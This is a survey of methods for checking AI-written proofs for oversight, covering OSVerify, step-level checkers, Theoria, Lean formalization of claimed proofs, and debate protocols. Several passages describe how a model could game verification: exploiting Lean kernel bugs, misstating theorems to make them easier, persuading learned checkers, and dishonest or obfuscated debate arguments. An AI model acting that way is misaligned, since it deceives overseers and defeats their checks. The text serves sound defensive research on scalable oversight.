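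The Putnam100 result for the trained validator is probably the least informative. Language models wrote all the invalid solutions in Putnam100, while the valid ones are all official solutions, so a checker can score higher by recognizing style. The training data also included other Putnam solutions. On Hard2Verify, language models wrote both the valid and invalid solutions, and OSVerify without training still beat voting by more than 15 points.

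Using more compute to split the solution further raises OSVerify's rejection rate, with most of the gain achieved by depth two. Extra validator votes also help, most of all when the user will tolerate no false rejections. Under that requirement, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of invalid FirstProof-Eval solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per solution, roughly half of them for validation. Voting performed worse than OSVerify even with the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, with the best settings for each method, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%.

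### The cost in expert reviews

Nie and colleagues convert these rates into human work. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, R the share of invalid ones rejected and F the share of valid ones lost. The average number of solutions that experts must review for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

The 1 counts the valid solution, and the fraction counts the invalid ones that pass with it. If 5% of candidates are valid and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of those, the formula reduces to 1 + 20(1 − R). At the FirstProof-Eval rates, experts would need about 13.8 reviews to find a valid solution with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained version, compared with 20 without a checker. If each review takes 20 hours, that is 276 hours with voting and 171 with the trained version.

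The saving depends heavily on p. If only one candidate in 100 is valid, experts must do about 40 reviews per valid solution, even with the trained validator.

### Eleven preprints and three conjectures

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, using a frontier model, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It reported a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and OpenAI's own models had missed all of these mistakes. Liu (2026), a co-author of the OSVerify paper, writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the model was GPT-6 Astra and that the topics included the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and distances between points in the plane.

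Human experts, whom the paper does not name, confirmed that the mistakes were real. The statements and proofs needed correction, but the main conclusions survived, so the mistakes were less serious than the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after its October release. That error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 more proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for work at the frontier.

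The review of the 11 preprints is good evidence that OSVerify finds errors other checks miss. It does not give a false-alarm rate, because the paper does not say how many reported errors the experts dismissed. The review also shows a limit of pass-or-reject verdicts. Discarding all 11 papers would have lost results that turned out to be repairable, so the error reports were more useful here than the verdicts.

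In other cases the errors were fatal. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in representation theory in which OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it and three AI reviews found nothing more, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI review, using models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the search method matters as well as the model. But this is a single draft, and one of its authors also helped develop OSVerify.

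OSVerify has also helped find proofs. The researchers connected it to Rethlas, an AI agent that writes proofs and revises them when a checker reports an error. The two systems produced proofs of three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a framework that relates certain integrals, called periods, to special values of the L-functions of number theory. Two of the conjectures concern the Plancherel algebra. The third, the automorphic commutator relation, describes the effect of swapping two operations, and earlier work had proved it only under extra technical assumptions.

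Nie and colleagues report that human experts confirmed all three proofs. For the third, Liu (2026) reports in *Automorphic commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* having checked the AI's proof, reorganized it and rewritten parts of it. Liu and Zeyu Wang had posed the conjecture, so few people are better qualified to check the proof, but Liu's check is not independent confirmation. Liu's paper was under review at a journal when Nie and colleagues wrote.

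### What a pass is worth

In the example with 5% valid candidates, about 88% of the solutions that pass the trained version are still invalid. If half the candidates were valid, the figure would be 28%. In both cases, the checker is so weak that an overseer could use a pass only to decide that a solution is worth an expert's time, and a safety review could not treat it as approval.

On FirstProof-Eval, accepting more false rejections hardly makes the checker stricter. The trained version rejects 57.8% of invalid solutions when it may reject no valid ones, 62.3% when it may reject up to 5% of valid ones, and 62.7% when it may reject up to 10%. This is probably because the proposer never finds a serious error in many of the remaining invalid solutions. If it reports nothing, the score is zero and no threshold can lead to a rejection.

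The researchers improved OSVerify's results on Hard2Verify by replacing its proposer with an existing method that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. Combined with OSVerify's validator, this method rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions at the 5% cap, compared with 84.7% for standard OSVerify. A safety team would therefore do better to use its compute for several different ways of finding errors than for a lower threshold.

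*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in economic theory, warns that the model that writes a proof and the models that check it can still miss the same errors. The danger grows when an AI system builds on results that have passed the checks. Liu describes Danus, a system whose AI workers prove small facts and add them to a shared store after a checker accepts them. One of its proofs relied on 499 such facts. If each accepted fact independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one of those 499 was false would be 39%.

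The overseer also has to decide what counts as an error. For FirstProof-Eval, the validator is instructed to accept expert-level sketches, so a missing derivation counts as minor if the solution states the claim and outlines a coherent way to prove it, even when a reader could not easily fill the gap. That is reasonable among specialists who will read the proof anyway. In a safety argument, such a gap may be where the conclusion fails, so the team would need to write stricter instructions.

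The experts who read the passing solutions also miss errors. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training had labeled every step in Hard2Verify, but when Nie and colleagues re-examined it, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked valid were invalid. One included the false claim that any division of a rectangle into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, must consist of parallel strips. A counterexample is a square divided into one wide rectangle on top and two side by side beneath it.

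## Certifying every step: language-model certificates and Lean proofs

DeepSeek's checker and OSVerify both pass a proof unless they confirm a serious error in it. Under a stricter rule, a proof passes only if the checker can justify every step separately, so an unsupported step fails even if nobody can refute it. Language models can apply this rule to proofs in ordinary prose, though they sometimes misjudge a step. Proof assistants such as Lean apply it mechanically, but only to proofs in a formal language.

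### What a step may rely on

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a step checker for prose proofs. An AI agent running on OpenAI's Codex 5.4 splits the proof into single deductions and writes each one out in more detail. The agent sorts everything a deduction uses into three lists. The local context contains statements from the proof itself that apply at that point, so an assumption made for one case lapses when the case ends. Global knowledge contains substantial facts from outside the proof, and the background theory contains routine logic and algebra.

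For example, one step in the usual proof that √2 is irrational goes from "a² is even" to "a is even." The step needs only two facts from the local context, that a² is even and that a is an integer, and one theorem from global knowledge, that an integer with an even square is itself even.

The strictest requirements apply to outside facts. The agent must write down each one exactly as the step uses it, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why it applies. The step stays open until the agent has done all three. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then rechecks whether the objection is only about wording. The proof passes once the agent has verified every step, and fails if the agent confirms a flaw or makes five attempts in a row without progress on the open steps.

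Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of FirstProof research problems. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed. Rejecting a flawed proof counted as a success only if the checker also located a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Way of checking | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
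| Codex 5.4 judges the whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 justifies every step | 8 | 10 |

The step checker and the sentence-by-sentence reader each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. On flawed proofs, they differ by one case, a proof by the AI research agent Aletheia that all three simpler methods repeatedly accepted. That proof calculates one number in two ways, gets ±1 and 0, and declares a contradiction. The 0 depends on the rule that if one space covers another k times, the covering space's compactly supported Euler characteristic is k times as large. The proof applies this rule to infinite complexes, where it is false.

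The deduction from the rule is valid, so a reader who checks only whether each sentence follows from earlier ones finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reader has to know that the rule is false, and Sun found that models are easily fooled when a proof presents an unfamiliar false fact in a rigorous format. The step checker wasn't fooled because it had to find a proof or a source for the rule. Even if it had found no counterexample, the step would have stayed open and the proof would have failed.

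The sample is too small to establish that the method is sound. A checker that misses a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. FirstProof is also public, and the agent could search the web, though Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned FirstProof. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen FirstProof material in training, in which case the other models may have seen it too. Otherwise, a one-line prompt did better than the step checker.

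The three valid proofs that the step checker rejected all relied on unstated conventions. One assumed that a group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements. Specialists in that field take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't require it, so the checker did not accept the assumption. The other two proofs divided by a matrix's diagonal entries, which could be zero under the stated condition. Specialists would call these rejections pedantic, but a safety reviewer might welcome them.

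### Certify or decline

A checker could instead add the missing convention and record the addition. The Theoria system can do this. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues tested it on small open-weight models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026). In Theoria, one model answers a question, and a second, the formalizer, rewrites the answer as a chain of steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or something given in the problem. Other models judge the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to answer.

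A system that may decline to certify an answer must be scored on both coverage, the share of all attempts it certifies, and precision, which here is the share of certified attempts whose final answer is correct. The researchers ran their strongest combination of models three times on each of three problem sets: 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 100 easier problems from MATH-500.

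| Questions | Correct without certification | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 87.6% | 35.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 94.7% | 21.1% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 98.5% | 86.7% |

Certification raised precision by 31 points on GPQA and 46 on AIME by discarding answers. On GPQA, the system gave 92 right answers and 13 wrong ones, whereas answering on all 300 attempts would have given about 169 right and 131 wrong. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. The AIME result rests on only 19 certified answers, 18 of them correct.

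Self-consistency, a much simpler method, is almost as precise as Theoria. A model answers the same question several times, and the system responds only if enough of the answers agree. Theoria writes about 45,000 tokens per question, enough for eight ordinary attempts. With eight attempts and a threshold set so that it also answered 35% of the questions, self-consistency got 29 of 35 answers right, or 82.9%. Theoria's 4.8-point lead has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better. With 30 attempts, which used 1.57 times as many tokens as Theoria in total, self-consistency answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

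Many attempts failed before reaching a judge, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the judges were strict. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems with a weaker combination of models, 12 attempts crashed and 88 finished. Of those 88, 52 never reached a judge because the formalizer didn't produce a valid chain of steps. In 117 of 277 responses, the formalizer made the clerical mistake of putting a fact's label where the answer should have gone. On AIME, the 90 attempts with the strongest combination led to 19 certificates, 69 crashes and two recorded refusals. More capable models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to how many sound arguments a well-built system would reject.

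The added conventions seem to make errors more likely. Of 54 GPQA answers that Theoria certified without adding a convention, 52 were correct, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. The second group may have contained harder questions, but some of the conventions did more than fill in a detail. One narrowed a question about high-energy regularization by restricting it to quantum field theories. Another set the speed of light to 1, which is a harmless choice of units.

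Unlike self-consistency, Theoria gives an argument that someone can inspect as well as an answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore had outside models audit the 105 certified GPQA arguments without showing them the correct answers. The auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the arguments, depending on how their audits were combined. The one auditor that read all 105 rejected 25 that had reached the right answer. Some of these rejections may be mistaken, because the auditors saw shortened versions of the arguments and no human settled the disagreements. Pairs of small open models approved about nine in ten arguments, but agreed on which ones to reject hardly more often than chance. The reliability of such a certificate depends on the models that issue it, and a second model's approval may add little.

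### How Lean checks a proof

Proof assistants check each step of a proof, so a language model doesn't have to judge it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this as the main reason for using Lean. Translating a paper into Lean used to be slow, specialized work, but Taylor now publishes instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model do it.

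A small program called the kernel decides whether a Lean proof is valid. The proof records which rule justifies each inference, and the kernel checks that every rule applies. For instance, one rule takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, and returns a proof of B. If the second proof establishes something slightly different from A, the kernel rejects the inference. The kernel contains no trained model, so a confident tone or a familiar format doesn't affect the result. It also doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

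A Lean proof can use an outside theorem only if that theorem is also proved in Lean, all the way back to a few axioms. Aletheia's false rule could not enter a Lean proof as a theorem, because nobody can write a proof of it. An author could still add it as a new axiom or as an assumption of the theorem being proved, so reviewers list a proof's axioms and read its assumptions. Conventions must also be stated explicitly. If an argument works only for linear groups, "linear" must appear in the formal statement, where a reader can see it.

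The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that a number turned up in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof would exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. This is a much stronger check than having one language model read a proof 64 times, because separately written programs are less likely to share the same mistake. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability.

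### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products, and the only difference is that half the terms of the determinant have a minus sign. Cancellation makes the determinant easy to compute. A 30 × 30 determinant takes fewer than 20,000 arithmetic operations, while the best known methods for the permanent need roughly 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion.

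Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) sets out the definitions. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and it may reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial degree and circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of VP polynomials, including the permanent. Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent needs circuits of size at least

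2<sup>Ω((log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup>,

where Ω hides a constant factor. A polynomial bound n<sup>c</sup> equals 2<sup>c log n</sup>, and (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually outgrows c log n for every c, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, which gives a slightly weaker bound but the same conclusion.

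Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, or roughly 1,000 lines of Lean per page of the paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. No mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

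Lean had verified every inference, so nobody needed to read the 73,000 lines looking for a faulty step. People did have to confirm that the formal theorem matched the one in the paper, with no missing assumption or altered definition, because Lean cannot check this. Suppose, for example, that the formal definition of VNP left out the limit on degree. The polynomial x<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> takes only n multiplications to compute, by repeated squaring, but its degree is too high for VP. It would therefore belong to the misdefined VNP and not to VP, and Lean's kernel would accept a two-line proof of the "theorem" VP ≠ VNP.

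Anthropic's bound is less vulnerable to this mistake because it concerns the permanent, a specific polynomial of degree n. Someone still has to check the formal definitions of the permanent, circuits and circuit size. If the definition of a circuit didn't allow reusing intermediate results, for example, the theorem would be a weaker one about formulas. Having two proofs helps a little. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at key points, so an error in one company's definitions may not appear in the other's.

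### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Three days earlier, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, which is 17 million lines long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read all the code.

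The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They used four tests that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the release. The tests check whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid without relying on a bug.

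The first test was easy because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. In one line of code, it states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is mathematically undefined there, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

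*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same exported proof. For the third test, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Two independent tools compared that file with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found an exact match. This guards against the trick of redefining something so that a theorem looks right but means something else, which would be hard to spot in 17 million lines.

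For the fourth test, the community ran the exported proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. The export was plain data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

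On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Language models can evidently find errors quickly in a long prose proof. But if they had found no errors, that would not have been enough for anyone to certify Masullo's proof the next day.

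### When the statement is the hard part

Few theorems already have a vetted one-line statement. Buzzard illustrates the danger of an unvetted statement with a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this error in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks.

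The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, which would take an expert about 187 hours to check at two minutes per line. When Buzzard wrote the post in November 2026, nobody he had met claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code proves it.

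This reasoning works only for some mistakes. The classification gives a complete list of the finite simple groups. If someone had defined one group on the list wrongly, the real group would be missing, so the statement would probably be false and no proof of it could compile. Any attempt to prove the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would also fail, exposing the mistake. But defining VNP without the degree limit makes the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the mistake. An AI under pressure to produce a proof has a reason to drift toward mistakes that make the theorem easier.

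Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the one a reader expects. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the conjecture itself had been formally checked. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

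A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without showing that the written argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a flawed argument into Lean, it may repair or replace a step. This matters to an overseer who plans to reuse the written method elsewhere, because Lean has not checked that method, but not to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

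### Where formal proof stops

Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it in Lean's language, and nobody knows how to state many of the claims that matter in AI oversight. "This model does not deceive its users" would require a formal definition of deception. People could write several, but each would probably leave out some behavior that other people consider deceptive. Lean could check a proof that a model is not deceptive under one of these definitions, but people would still have to choose which definition to use.

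Facts about the physical world enter a formal proof only as assumptions. The Navier–Stokes result is a theorem about equations that treat a fluid as continuous, so it does not show that water in a tank could reach infinite speed. A proof that a program never sends a file without permission applies to a model of the program and its hardware, so it does not cover a faulty chip or an employee who photographs the screen. Such assumptions can easily be the largest source of risk. If a safety argument rests on 30 factual premises, each independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 55%, even if the deduction is flawless.

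Other questions call for judgment, such as whether a set of tests was thorough enough or whether a benefit justifies a risk. Formal proof is also not yet practical for many questions with definite answers. Sun argues that prose checking remains necessary in advanced mathematics because libraries such as Mathlib are incomplete. As a compromise, Gupta and colleagues suggest formalizing a sample of problems and using Lean's results to measure how reliable language-model judges are on them. People would still have to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

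Within these limits, the case for formal oversight is strong. How much people must check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to agree on one line of code and the definitions behind it, and machines did the rest in minutes. The kernel is also a much safer source of reward in training than a learned checker, because a model cannot raise its score by writing more persuasively. The model could still gain from a badly written statement, so someone would have to vet the statements before training.

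Critics of formalization mostly object to how people use it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating prose faithfully into formal language is, informally speaking, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a general guarantee for automatic translation, but experts can still check a particular short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it hastily is likely to cause "lasting damage". For oversight, the obvious hazard is a library of AI-written definitions that nobody has examined, since an error in one definition would affect every theorem that uses it.

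DeMillo and Lipton argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only once people have absorbed it. Their argument applies especially to a proof that exists only as 17 million lines of code. Not understanding such a proof hardly matters for deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It matters more in a safety argument about a system that keeps changing, because people who don't know why the proof works will find it harder to see which changes would invalidate its assumptions.

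## Doubly-efficient debate: a full argument of which the judge checks one step

Many arguments that matter for oversight include steps that people have to judge because Lean cannot check them, such as "this study has a serious flaw". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a protocol for such arguments that lies between debate and exhaustive verification. One AI works through the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. A second AI checks every step, and the human judge looks only at the one it disputes.

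The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater can finish in a reasonable time, whereas the 2018 proposal limited only the judge's time.

### Halving a computation of a million steps

The simplest version applies to a computation, a fixed procedure that both AIs know. Each step updates the procedure's state, which is the information it must keep for later steps. Some steps require a human judgment, which the AIs predict instead of asking a person.

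Suppose a company wants to know how many of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) customer comments are complaints. The procedure takes the comments in order and adds one to a running count whenever a person would call the comment a complaint. The defender reports 300,000 complaints, but the critic has gone through the same comments and counted 299,999.

The defender states its count at the midpoint, after comment 524,288. If the critic has a different number there, it disputes the first half. If the numbers match, the mistake must come later, so it disputes the second half. The defender then states its count at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the critic chooses again. After 20 rounds, one comment is left. The two AIs agree that the count before it was 214,650, and the defender claims that this comment raised the count to 214,651. The judge reads the comment and decides whether it is a complaint.

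If the total is wrong, the critic always has a false half to dispute, as in the 2018 prime-counting example. If the total is right and the defender is honest, both halves are correct every time, and the debate ends at a step that the judge will approve.

If the critic disputes a correct half, the defender can win by telling the truth from then on. But this critic never has to guess which half to dispute, because it can rerun the procedure and compare the results.

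### What the theorem guarantees

In this version, the judge must also read the 20 states that the defender gives. That is easy when each state is a running count, but if each included a 200-page draft, the judge would have 20 drafts to read. A second version avoids this by having the defender write out every step while the judge reads only the disputed one and the earlier entries it uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used this protocol to count the bits a judge must read. The judge can also question a fresh copy of the defender that cannot see the rest of the debate. This is called cross-examination, and it makes it harder for a dishonest defender to keep its story consistent.

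For a procedure with T steps, in which each question to a person is l bits long, the costs are:

- honest debater's time: O(T log T)
- judge's time: O(l log T)
- human queries: O(1)

The O means "up to a constant factor". The log T arises because the debaters have to keep track of their place in the record, and writing down a position among T steps takes about log₂ T bits. With a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so an honest debater's work is about 20 times T, up to that constant. The number of human queries doesn't depend on T, and one query is enough if people's judgments are consistent.

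The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. If the record is correct, a dishonest critic has no bad step to point to. A record that ends in a wrong answer must contain at least one step that does not follow from the entries before it, however much computing power the liar has, and an honest critic can find such a step by running the procedure once. In 2018, Irving and colleagues treated the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical matter, but for arguments of this kind it is a theorem.

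The defender can also devise the argument, for example by proposing a research plan and justifying each part. The time bound then covers defending the plan but not finding it.

### The opponent does the exhaustive checking

At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 35,000 hours to judge all the comments, or almost 20 years of full-time work. With the debate protocol, the judge needs two minutes. But the defender still has to work through a million steps, and the critic has to compute or examine every one of them, so it is in effect an exhaustive checker that is allowed to report one error.

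Under this limit, false alarms can make the critic lose the debate. If it wrongly flags one sound step in 100, it will have about 10,000 wrongly flagged steps along with the real flaw, and if it picks one of them at random, it will almost certainly lose. It could check the flagged steps a second time, as OSVerify does, before naming one.

An honest defender has a similar problem. If it mispredicts one human judgment in 10,000, its record will contain about 100 steps that the judge would reject, and a dishonest critic could defeat a correct conclusion by finding just one of them. The theorem avoids this by assuming that both AIs can predict human judgments accurately, though the paper acknowledges that this may overestimate their ability.

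Under the plan for doubly-efficient debate, people judge debates only during training. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but developers trust the defender's answer unless the critic objects. Soundness then depends entirely on how well the critic has learned to find flaws.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. This protocol doesn't require equal ability, since an honest critic that can rerun the procedure beats a liar of any ability. The assumption that one AI is truthful is a more serious problem, because the theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy but not that training will produce an honest critic. If the two models misjudge the same step, neither will dispute it.

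### When people disagree about a step

People would disagree about some of the comments, so one version of the debate treats each human judgment as the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and the defender claims that 75% of people would see such a flaw in a particular study.

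The AIs then draw an answer at random, with a 75% chance of yes, and continue the review with that answer. To keep the defender from picking whichever answer suits it, each AI supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the answer. If either AI chooses its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. If the critic thinks the 75% is wrong, it stops the debate and the question goes to human raters. The defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

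A dishonest defender can exploit "close enough". It can shift every probability by an amount too small for the raters to detect, and over a million steps these shifts can add up to a different conclusion. The authors therefore require the procedure to be K-Lipschitz:

|P(M<sup>O</sup> accepts) − P(M<sup>O′</sup> accepts)| < K × max<sub>z</sub> |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|.

Here M is the procedure, O gives the true probabilities of human answers, O′ gives any altered set of probabilities, and z ranges over the possible questions. If K is 5 and no probability changes by more than 0.001, the chance that the procedure accepts changes by less than 0.005.

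For example, suppose a procedure asks 1,000 people a question and reports the share who say yes. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the share changes by at most one percentage point. If the procedure instead reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even, a 1% chance of error in each answer makes the result no better than a coin toss. The paper argues that a result this sensitive to error would mean little anyway, because human answers always contain small errors.

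That is convincing for surveys, but many ordinary arguments are fragile too. In a chain of 1,000 deductions that must all hold, lowering each step's chance of approval from 100% to 99.9% reduces the whole chain's chance to about 37%. K is then at least 632. The number of human queries grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below √T, which is about 32 for this chain. Asking several people about each step and taking the majority answer can remedy this, because small shifts in individual answers then have little effect.

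Even when K is 1, the constant number of queries is large. In the published proof, the judge collects about 20 million human answers to test one disputed probability to within 1/600, whereas asking one person about every step of a million-step procedure takes only a million answers. With these constants, the noisy version saves human effort only on much longer arguments, though a tighter proof might reduce the constants. An honest side is also guaranteed only to win at least 60% of the time, so 99% reliability requires taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates.

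DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the noisy version correct in Lean, with different constants. It measures time only by the number of questions the participants ask. It does not show that real models can predict human judgments this precisely.

### When a full argument is too expensive

The paper's main example is training a model to write legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but an expert cannot read a whole contract each time the model needs feedback. With this protocol, the expert would read only a few sentences, however long the contract.

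The defender, however, has to justify the entire contract. This is manageable if it can defend each clause separately, but clauses can conflict, and a contract with 3,000 clauses has about 4.5 million pairs. At 500 words per pair, arguing that no two clauses conflict would take more than two billion words. If three clauses together could cause a problem, the defender would have to cover about 4.5 billion combinations. A lawyer would examine only the combinations that looked risky, but the theorem doesn't cover an argument that skips the rest.

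*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in software, using the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, the AI would explain only the parts that a reviewing AI challenged. The reviewer might claim that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute could come down to which version of a library the company's servers run, which a person can quickly look up. In doubly-efficient debate, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The paper calls this "a significant sacrifice". In return, doubly-efficient debate prevents a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, which is possible in ordinary recursive debate.

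Some correct answers may have no argument that a person could check, even step by step. A neural network might recognize a disease in a scan from patterns that no doctor can describe. The defender could write out every multiplication in the network, and a judge could check any one of them. But this would show only that the defender had run the network correctly, not that the patient has the disease.

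## Prover-estimator debate: arguments too large to write out

When an argument is too long to write out, debaters can expand a single branch that the critic chooses. But the critic may know that the argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, lets the honest side estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

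In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems before human judges. They changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or shifting the meaning of their words. They found no fix for long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

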